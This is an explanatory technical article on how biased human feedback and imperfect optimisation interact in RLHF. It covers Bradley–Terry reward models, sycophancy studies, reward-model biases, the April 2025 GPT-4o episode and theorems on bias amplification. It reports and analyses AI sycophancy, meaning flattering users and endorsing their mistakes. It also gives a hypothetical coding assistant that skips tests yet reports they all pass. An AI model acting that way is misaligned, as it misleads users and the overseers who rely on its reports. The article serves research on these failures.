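# How approximate planning interacts with biased human feedback

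## Learned rewards, planners and their two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems, chiefly language models, to behave in ways that people rate highly. People compare samples of a system's output, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the system to raise its predicted rating. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls these processes feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation, where a "policy" is a system's rule for choosing what to do or write. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of a larger set of "post-training" methods, which also includes instruction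 tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

This process has two sources of error. Human judgements can be systematically wrong, so that the learned rating favours the wrong things. The optimisation procedure almost never finds the highest-rated behaviour, because it tries a limited number of candidates, stops early or looks only a short way ahead. The two errors sometimes add up, but a weak optimiser can also miss the behaviour that a faulty rating favours.

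### From choices to scores

In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking an assistant why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, the other refers vaguely to physics, and an annotator picks the first. Now suppose the user also suggests that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. Answer A corrects the user and explains scattering, while Answer B agrees with the user. An annotator chooses between them, and the developer collects many thousands of such choices on many prompts.

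From these choices the developer trains a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour so as to predict human judgements. In practice it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Writing $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the two scores, it gives the probability that a person prefers A as

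$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is σ(1), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same chance, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this is logistic regression on reward differences. The resulting score represents whatever aspects of the answer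 the annotators used, so if they judged by tone, it measures tone. The formula is also only a convenient assumption about how people choose; Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

The proxy reward is the score the developer optimises, and the true reward is the quality people would want on full and accurate reflection. Developers train a proxy because nobody can compute the true reward directly.

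### Planners and planner error

A score affects behaviour only when some procedure acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as a function that takes a reward and outputs a policy. They wanted to separate what a person values from how well they pursue it, but the definition also fits machines. It covers any procedure that turns a reward into behaviour, including some that few people would call planning, such as drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

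An exact planner would return the behaviour with the highest possible proxy reward. For the assistant, that would mean searching over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces there are about $10^{470}$ answers that are 100 pieces long, so real planners cut corners, and they do it in different ways. A planner that draws only a few samples cannot return an answer it never drew. A planner that trains the policy by small local updates moves from current behaviour to slightly better behaviour nearby, and may stop or get stuck well short of the optimum. A narrow step-by-step search keeps the partial answers that look best so far and throws away openings that would have led somewhere better. A planner with a short horizon counts only the rewards of the next few steps; the limiting case is Armstrong and Mindermann's "greedy planner", which takes whichever action has the highest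 immediate reward. (Horizons matter less for a single chat answer, where the reward model usually gives one score to the whole response, than for tasks with many steps.)

Planner error is the gap in proxy reward between the best possible behaviour and what the planner finds. If $\hat V(\pi)$ is the average proxy reward of a policy π, then

$$\text{planner error} = \max_{\pi} \hat V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi_{\text{found}}).$$

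This has the same form as the "regret" that Armstrong and Mindermann use, which is the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the policy followed. Regret measures planner error if it is calculated with the proxy reward, and what people lose if it is calculated with the true reward. Changing the planner can reduce one while increasing the other.

### Bias and noise

Annotators' choices contain at least two kinds of error, and the way to tell them apart is to ask what happens as labels multiply.

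Suppose that on full reflection people would rate answer A one point above answer B, so that 73% of careful judges would choose A. If tired annotators pick at random on one comparison in five, the expected share choosing A drops to 68%. The observed share will typically land within about 5 percentage points of that figure with 100 labels, and within about half a point with 10,000. This scatter is noise, which averages out with more labels. The random picking also shrinks the fitted gap between A and B from 1 to 0.78, and more labels don't correct that, but A stays ahead.

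Suppose instead that the annotators are attentive but like to see a user's view confirmed, which adds 1.5 points to the perceived score of B. B comes out half a point ahead, and 62% of annotators choose it. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. After 10,000 comparisons, there is hardly any statistical doubt that annotators prefer B. Feedback bias is a systematic error of this kind in human judgements, which more labels of the same kind do not remove.

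*BA-DPO* (2026) presents a compact way to write this down, which it takes from earlier work by Ferrara and colleagues. Evaluator $k$ perceives the score of answer $i$ as

$$s_i + \theta_k\, \delta_{g_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the answer's quality, $g_i$ is the group it belongs to (agreeing or correcting, say), $\delta_{g_i}$ encodes that group as a number and $\theta_k$ is the strength of that evaluator's lean. When both answers belong to the same group, the extra term cancels, and the comparison still reveals quality. Only mixed pairs carry the bias. So a reward model can be quite good at ranking two corrections against each other while it misranks corrections against agreement.

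The subscript on θ also matters. If some annotators lean toward agreement and others lean away from it, a large pool will cancel much of the effect, but a lean that most annotators share will remain. Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can correlate across annotators. They also expect feedback on work that is hard to evaluate to be biased in unknown ways. If that is so, researchers can't simply estimate θ and subtract it.

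*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) excludes noise from a theoretical analysis of sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. The paper assumes that the developer knows the exact probability of every choice and that the reward model can represent any reward function. Under these assumptions, any bias toward agreement in the scores comes from the people who made the choices.

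### KL divergence and optimisation pressure

The starting policy is the assistant's behaviour before anyone optimises the reward. Suppose the starting policy corrects the user on the sky prompt 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time, and the biased reward model gives 0 to a correction and 0.5 to agreement. A simple planner draws two answers and keeps the one with the higher score, which is called best-of-N with N equal to 2. It outputs agreement whenever at least one draw agrees, which has probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$.

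KL divergence measures how far such a change has moved the policy. For a new distribution $P$ and an original $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here the KL divergence is $0.36 \log(0.36/0.20) + 0.64 \log(0.64/0.80)$, or about 0.07 with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A policy that always agreed would have a divergence of $\log(1/0.20)$, about 1.61. People often call KL divergence a distance, but strictly it is not one, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result.

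Optimisation pressure is how strongly the planner pushes toward high proxy reward. In best-of-N the pressure rises with N. In training it depends on the number of steps and on how heavily the developer penalises departures from the starting policy. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 subtract a penalty proportional to KL divergence, according to Lambert, and the exact solution of the penalised problem has a simple form: multiply the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, a larger β means more pressure. With β at 1 the assistant agrees 29% of the time, with β at 4 it agrees 65% of the time, and with β at 10 the figure is 97%. (Lambert uses the same letter for the weight of the penalty, so there a large β means *little* pressure.)

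When a policy is optimised hard enough against a faulty proxy reward, it can reach a stage called overoptimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy, as Lambert explains, earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer matches what people wanted.

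### Where these errors sit in learning theory

Statistical learning theory has its own standard way of dividing up error, and the two errors here fit it only partly. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write the excess error of a learned function as a sum,

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{app}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{est}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}.$$

Approximation error arises because the family of functions the developer chose may not contain the best predictor. Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample, and more examples lower it. A larger family of functions lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error. Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm stops before it has found the best fit to the sample, and more computation lowers it. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this split for modern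 networks, with "statistical" in place of "estimation".

All three terms concern how the reward model is fitted, and none of them includes feedback bias. Their sum measures the model's distance from the best possible predictor of the labels, and if the labels are biased, that predictor reproduces the bias. A reward model with zero excess error on the annotators' choices would still put answer B half a point ahead.

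Planner error is an optimisation error, but it arises in a later optimisation that uses the finished reward model's scores. Lambert applies the terms to RLHF in much the same way. Approximation error occurs when reward models cannot fit people's preferences, estimation error when they overfit during training, and optimisation error when the policy is trained. Lambert considers it an open research question which of these errors cause which of the familiar failures of overoptimised chat models.

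The word "bias" also has two meanings here. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) notes that statisticians call approximation error "bias" and estimation error "variance". This statistical bias comes from the choice of model family, so it would exist even if the annotators made no mistakes. Feedback bias is error in the labels themselves, which a flawless model would not remove.

Bottou and Bousquet also make an early case for imprecision. They argue that there is little point in fitting the training sample very accurately, since it only approximates the real target, and that on a fixed computing budget a rough optimiser can do better because it leaves time to process more examples. This argument assumes that the sample is centred on the right target. Biased feedback breaks that assumption, so if a rough planner helps in that case, it must be for some other reason.

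### Two baselines for "amplifies"

To say that a planner amplifies a bias is to say that it makes the wrongly favoured behaviour more frequent, and the obvious question is more frequent than what. One baseline is the starting policy. The other is what an exact planner would do with the same reward. The sky example gives different verdicts on the two:

| Planner | Agrees with the user | Average proxy reward | Planner error | KL from starting policy |
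|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 20% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Best of 2 | 36% | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Best of 8 | 83% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Exact | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.61 |

Best-of-2 amplifies the bias, raising the rate of agreement from 20% under the starting policy to 36%. But an exact planner would agree every time under the same reward, so someone who measured only the 36% would underestimate how bad the reward model is.

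A small change to the example reverses the second verdict. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers are unusually clear and tactful corrections, which annotators like even more than agreement and give a score of 1. Plain corrections make up 79% of answers and agreement the remaining 20%. The exact planner now always gives the tactful correction and never agrees with the user. Best-of-2 rarely draws that answer and agrees 36% of the time, while best-of-8 agrees 77% of the time. The annotators' bias is the same as before, but the approximate planner now amplifies it relative to both baselines, because a different behaviour has the highest proxy reward and the approximate planner rarely finds it.

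A comparison with an exact planner also needs a stated objective. Under a KL penalty with β at 4, the exact solution of the original two-answer example agrees 65% of the time, so a training run that reached only 50% would hide bias relative to that figure. The gap between 65% and 100% comes from the penalty the developer chose, so better optimisation of the penalised objective would not close it.

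Shapira and colleagues define amplification relative to the starting policy and analyse KL-penalised training as if the planner were exact. They acknowledge that deployed systems only approximate both reward learning and optimisation, which could alter the amplification they predict. A related problem arises in planning with learned models of an environment. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use "planner overfitting" for behaviour that a planner has optimised to exploit errors in its model, and they address it by restricting the plans it considers. These errors are in the model of the environment, which can be wrong without any human bias. Whether the same restriction helps when the errors are biases that people share depends on which plans those biases cause to score highest.

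## How bias in human judgements enters the reward model

Raters' choices lean one way, and training then turns those choices into the scores that a planner uses. Training can add errors too, so a reward model may favour flattery or bullet points even if people don't. Researchers have measured bias in both the choices and the scores, in a few cases on the same pairs of answers, and for some biases the two measurements don't match.

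### Agreement with the user

The standard explanation of sycophancy is that raters like answers that agree with the user. The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing human preference data. Shapira and colleagues summarise the result as showing that raters were more likely to prefer answers closer to the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

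*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study that found a weaker and less consistent effect. It used examples from three collections of human comparisons in which the user had made a claim. People had chosen the preferred answers, and a language model then graded how agreeable each answer was, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the model matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The main measure is a margin, calculated as how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

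| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin, all claims | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose crowdworkers played the user. Chatbot Arena is an open website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries.

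Agreeing with a valid claim is usually the right answer, so the margin on valid factual claims is mostly not a bias. The last column, where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, is closer to feedback bias. Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer in these cases, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The strength of the lean towards agreement, θ in the earlier notation, therefore varies with the raters and the topic, and perhaps with the instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained on a dataset full of valid claims, where agreeing is usually correct, could learn to reward agreement itself. They audited labels and did not train reward models on them, so this remains a conjecture.

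A controlled experiment found a similar result for people and a stronger preference for sycophancy in language models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. To test sycophancy, they used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique, and took the majority of three human judgements on each pair. People chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. However, the sycophancy was fairly blatant, with praise for the user's "insightful question", and people who resist that may still reward subtler forms.

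Reward models can favour a user's wrong answer even when they would otherwise score the right one highest. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions where the model gave its highest score to the right answer. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured the user's answer in 24 to 63% of cases. One of the newer models, AllenAI-Llama-8B, agreed with 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58% of incorrect ones. The experiment measured the trained models' scores, so it can't show how much of this bias came from human raters.

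Bias can also come from written instructions. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". This error was in an AI judge's rubric and involved no human rater. The researchers had also deliberately picked values likely to cause problems.

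### Length, formatting and a confident tone

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that always picking the longer answer matches 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another preference dataset. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 57.1% corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.29. Longer answers often contain more information, so only part of that advantage is bias. Singhal and colleagues had earlier also found that preferred answers tended to be longer, a pattern that can lead a reward model to use length as a sign of quality.

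Some developers have overcorrected for the human preference for longer answers. Fein and colleagues compared incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with two versions of the correct answer, a short one averaging 171 words and a padded one averaging 477. An older reward model, built on the DeBERTa language model, picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long right one. A reward model in use today may therefore be biased against long answers, even though the people whose judgements it is meant to predict are biased towards them.

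People and reward models mostly agree about formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set and found that when only one answer had a list structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. People also favoured structure in the controlled rewrites, where reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. Whether this preference counts as bias depends on whether the list made the answer more helpful.

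In the training data, the answer with more jargon won only slightly more often than not (54.4% of the time), but reward models contradicted the human majority on more than half of the controlled pairs for jargon. Across all five features in the study, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. Most of that error arose after labelling, when the reward model learned to score answers.

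A small share of biased labels can strongly bias a reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added false labels favouring bold text (0.7% of training pairs) and lists (1.4%) to a set of about 71,600 comparisons. The resulting reward model scored bold answers higher 89.0% of the time and lists higher 92.5% of the time. These labels simulate human bias in a rather strong form. The bold pairs had identical wording, so only formatting could explain the label, whereas answers in ordinary comparisons differ in many ways that could explain it. Still, the result means that the size of a bias in the data is a poor guide to its size in the reward model's scores.

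Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in 2023 that assertive wording made crowdworkers less likely to mark factual errors. Fein and colleagues tested for an equivalent bias in five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by 22.6% on average. Some penalty for needless hedging is reasonable, but all five models also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with a hedge, which is harder to defend.

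### Approval of what the rater cannot see

Raters can also produce a biased reward without leaning toward any style at all, if they see only part of what happened. Suppose a rater sees an observation $o$, such as a final report, and must guess at the underlying events $s$. A sensible rater values the report at its expected worth,

$$r_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\, r(s),$$

where $P(s \mid o)$ is the rater's belief about what happened and $r(s)$ is its true worth. A reward model trained on such choices learns $r_{\text{obs}}$, even with unlimited data.

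Suppose a coding assistant finishes a repair and reports that all tests pass. The work is worth 2 if they do pass, and −2 if the assistant silently skipped them and the repair is broken. A rater who believes that such reports are accurate 90% of the time values the clean report at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. Another run produces a candid report of two remaining failures, which is worth 1, and the rater values it correctly. The rater prefers the clean report 65% of the time, whether or not the tests were skipped. When they were skipped and the repair is broken, a rater who could see this would choose the candid report 95% of the time.

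A rater who overrates bad work because it looks good is also giving biased feedback, and a planner that searches for high scores can get them by producing more of that work.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may also penalise vague answers too little, because a claim with no specifics is hard to prove wrong. But on their controlled research questions, reward models favoured vague answers much more than people did, so poor checking by raters can't be the whole explanation.

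### A statistic for the lean toward agreement

A developer who knows how often agreeing answers win might expect to know which way the reward will lean. Shapira and colleagues show that win rates alone are not enough. For a given prompt, let $y_1$ be an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, each drawn as the starting policy would produce them. The bias statistic converts the win probability of each such mixed pair to log-odds and then averages:

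$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of one answer beating another equal the difference between their scores. In the sky example, agreement won 62% of the time, so $B$ and the score difference were both 0.5.

Their Theorem 4 assumes that some set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly. Let the mean reward gap $\Delta$ be the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. Under this assumption, $B$ is positive if and only if $\Delta$ is positive. The proof also shows that $B = \Delta$, because each pair's log-odds is a difference of two scores, and the average of those differences is the difference of the averages.

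The averaging allows a few heavy defeats to outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose agreeing answers win with probability 0.55 in 90% of pairs and with probability 0.05 in the other 10%, perhaps because one agreeing answer in ten is embarrassingly wrong. The log-odds are 0.20 and −2.94, so

$$B = 0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times (-2.94) \approx -0.11.$$

Agreement is more likely to win in nine pairs out of ten, but its learned reward is lower on average. Agreement wins exactly 50% of comparisons overall in this example, but $B$ can be negative even when agreement wins more than half. If its win probability is 0.60 in nine pairs out of ten and 0.01 in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons and $B$ is about −0.09.

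A negative mean gap offers only limited reassurance, because the mean gap determines which way behaviour moves under weak optimisation pressure, and stronger pressure gives more weight to the highest scores. In the first version of the example, where the starting agreement rate is 20%, a KL-penalised planner with β = 1 already raises agreement slightly, to 21.6%.

Theorem 5 deals with choices that no set of scores can reproduce. Let ε be the average gap between the true and the fitted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose all those probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

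$$\Delta \ge B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.1, the allowance for misfit is 0.22, so a $B$ of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.28. If some pairs are as lopsided as 98 to 2, the allowance grows to about 1.02, which is larger than $B$, so no gap is guaranteed.

Shapira and colleagues construct an example that shows why the allowance is needed. A prompt has four possible answers, two agreeing (*a* and *b*) and two correcting (*c* and *d*). Raters prefer *b* to *d* 98% of the time, *d* to *c* 94% of the time, and *c* to *b* 64% of the time. No set of scores can represent this cycle. Here $B$ is +0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put agreement 0.07 below correction.

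The paper offers two reasons why raters might lean toward agreement. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder, or may share the user's mistake. The second reason leads to the conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic rewards than independent raters. The Arena figures above support this only weakly. Arena voters are real users and showed the largest lean toward agreement on invalid moral claims, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

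### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure how often the gap is positive, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from two standard test sets, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, in versions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they had one model generate 128 answers, half under an instruction to support the user's stance and never correct it, and half under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged a previous reply than when the user suggested a wrong answer.

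On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction. The positive gaps are also hard to attribute entirely to agreement, because the two instructions produce different styles as well as different content, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth, which may raise the reward on their own. A few prompts have no fact to correct, such as one that asks the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. Because the instructions forced an even split, the figure describes how reward models score agreement, not how often an assistant would agree unprompted. The reward models were small by current standards, with at most about 7 billion parameters, although the rate hardly changed across a more than tenfold range of sizes.

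### Rater state

The biases described so far all depend on properties of the answers. Labels may also depend on the rater's condition that day. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes a person's knowledge and exhaustion in the "feedback state" behind a label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes more specifically that raters under sustained distress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation.

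They calculate how such a shift could survive averaging. If 20% of labels come from raters in that state, and the state raises those raters' preference for a validating answer by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the fitted score difference moves by about 0.12. Shared working conditions make the shift harder to detect without changing its average size. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a thousand raters in groups of 200 provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent ones.

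These values are all illustrative. The strain is documented mainly in content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about preference raters is limited. Their most direct prediction is that raters exposed to more distressing material will more strongly prefer unconditional validation, which only companies with rater-level records can test. Their other four predictions concern trained models. For example, models should validate users most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and at near-normal levels on neutral questions.

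Outsiders can use the proposed audit to look for that pattern. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers per prompt from each model. Software measures features such as how early validation appears and how much of it precedes any practical help. The authors plan a pilot on three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. A positive result would show that the measures work, but it wouldn't show that tired or distressed raters caused the pattern, since the developer might have wanted a warmer assistant. Drift in labels over a working session, after controlling for topic and changes in guidelines, would be much better evidence that the raters' state was the cause.

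### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI first said publicly that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A few days later it explained that the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It judged that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The episode is good evidence that user approval can favour agreement, but OpenAI did not separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, so it is hard to tell how strongly.

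Before release, OpenAI's standard offline evaluations gave good results, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The live trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured user approval, which was the signal under suspicion. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that reward models in general have the same problem, because a developer who checks one against held-out labels from the same raters will count their shared bias as accuracy.

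## How planner error and reward bias combine

The harm from a biased reward model depends on the behaviour a planner finds when using it. Two planners using the same scores can therefore lose very different amounts of true reward, and the stronger optimiser sometimes loses more.

### Splitting the lost reward

Let $V(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy π and $\hat V(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. Write $\pi^*$ for the ideal policy, which has the highest true reward, and $\pi_f$ for the policy the planner finds. Adding and subtracting the proxy reward of each policy splits the loss into three parts:

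$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_f) = \underbrace{V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)}_{\text{underrating of the ideal}} + \underbrace{\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi_f)}_{\text{planner term}} + \underbrace{\hat V(\pi_f) - V(\pi_f)}_{\text{overrating of the find}}$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any reward model and any planner. The two kinds of reward only need to be measured from a common zero, because Bradley–Terry scores are fixed only up to a constant. Raising every proxy score by one point lowers the underrating by one point and raises the overrating by the same amount.

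The planner term differs from the planner error defined earlier because it compares the policy found with the ideal policy instead of the highest-scoring one. It is therefore negative when the planner finds a policy that outscores the ideal one.

In the sky example, careful judges would score agreement one point below correction, but the biased reward model scores it half a point above. If correction scores zero on both scales, the ideal policy always corrects the user, and the reward model rates that policy accurately. If the policy found agrees a fraction $a$ of the time, the planner term is $-0.5a$, the overrating is $1.5a$, and people lose the sum, $a$. As planner error falls, the loss therefore rises from 0.36 points with best-of-2 to 0.83 with best-of-8 and a full point with an exact planner, which has zero planner error.

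Planner error and reward bias don't just add up, because the amount of overrating depends on the outcome the planner reaches. Reducing planner error therefore doesn't always recover the same amount of true reward, and it can even lower true reward. In the sky example, each 0.1 points of proxy reward that the planner gains adds 0.3 points of overrating, so people end up 0.2 points worse off.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) also notes that even when a reward model is accurate on average, optimisation can concentrate on answers whose reward it greatly overestimates. The paper lists the analysis of this effect among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) divides the loss differently, into concentration, optimisation and generalisation errors. Here, optimisation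 error is the gap to a stationary point of the training objective, and the size of the gradient controls it. A small gradient suggests that training has settled, but much higher-scoring behaviour may still exist elsewhere.

### Restricting what the planner considers

If better planning can hurt, it may help to let the planner consider fewer policies. Arumugam and colleagues prove a bound on what such a restriction can cost. Let Π be the class of policies the planner considers, ρ the policy in Π with the highest true reward, and $\hat\rho$ the one with the highest proxy reward. Then

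$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\rho) \;\le\; \big[V(\pi^*) - V(\rho)\big] + 2\max_{p \in \Pi} \big|V(p) - \hat V(p)\big|.$$

The bracket is the value lost by restricting the choice of policy to Π, and the maximum is the largest error in evaluating any policy in Π. Adding policies to Π can only lower the bracket and raise the maximum. A larger class contains better policies, but also more policies that score well due to the error.

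The proof uses the same trick of adding and subtracting:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\rho) = [V(\pi^*) - V(\rho)] + [V(\rho) - \hat V(\rho)] + [\hat V(\rho) - \hat V(\hat\rho)] + [\hat V(\hat\rho) - V(\hat\rho)].$$

The bracket comparing ρ with $\hat\rho$ by proxy reward can't be positive, because $\hat\rho$ has the highest proxy reward in Π. Dropping it therefore can't decrease the total. Each of the two brackets comparing true reward with proxy reward is at most the maximum in the theorem.

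Arumugam and colleagues state the theorem for two environments that share a reward function but differ in their transitions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The proof uses only two ways of valuing a policy and the fact that $\hat\rho$ is the best policy in Π by one of them. Because it doesn't depend on the transitions, it also covers a wrong reward in a correctly modelled environment. It extends to an imperfect planner too, with the bound growing by ε if the planner falls short of $\hat\rho$ by up to ε in proxy reward. In this bound the errors add because it allows for the worst case of each, so it can't show a case in which planner error helps.

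Their follow-up result does not apply to feedback bias. When the error comes from estimating each transition from $n$ samples, the misjudgement term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times the data halves it. They tested this on random ten-state problems, with models learned from 5 to 50 short recorded runs, and restricted the planner to policies that act at random a fixed share of the time. An intermediate share worked best, and the best share fell as the data grew, because the error was sampling noise. When raters share a bias, additional labels contain the same bias, so they give no similar reason to relax the restriction.

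Restricting a planner to a class that includes the overrated behaviour but excludes the good behaviour is worse than not restricting it, so it matters which behaviours the planner makes more common.

### Which behaviours become more frequent

Shapira and colleagues answer this for two planners. Let $g$ equal 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a mistaken user, and 0 otherwise. Their Theorem 1 concerns the exact solution of KL-penalised training, which weights each answer by $e^{\beta r}$. The behaviour's frequency then changes by

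$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi_\beta$ the trained one. The behaviour spreads exactly when it goes together, among the starting policy's answers, with a high value of $e^{\beta r}$. If the behaviour has starting frequency $p$, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over answers with and without it. In the sky example with β at 4, this gives $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (7.39 - 1)/2.28 = 0.45$, which takes agreement from 20% to the 65% found earlier.

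The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the starting policy almost never shows the behaviour, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is little amplification in a model confident in its own knowledge. But this depends on the pressure, β. If agreement starts at 1% instead of 20%, it rises to only 7% when β is 4, but to 60% when β is 10.

Theorem 2 covers weak pressure, where $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$ and the change in the behaviour's frequency is roughly $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r)$. If this covariance is positive on average over prompts, some range of small β makes the behaviour more frequent. For a single prompt, the covariance has the same sign as the mean reward gap, which the bias statistic of the previous section predicts. The proof also shows that, at any β, the frequency changes with β at a rate equal to the covariance between $g$ and $r$ *under the current policy*.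 The direction of change can therefore reverse as training alters which answers are common.

Theorem 3 does the same for best-of-N. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big).$$

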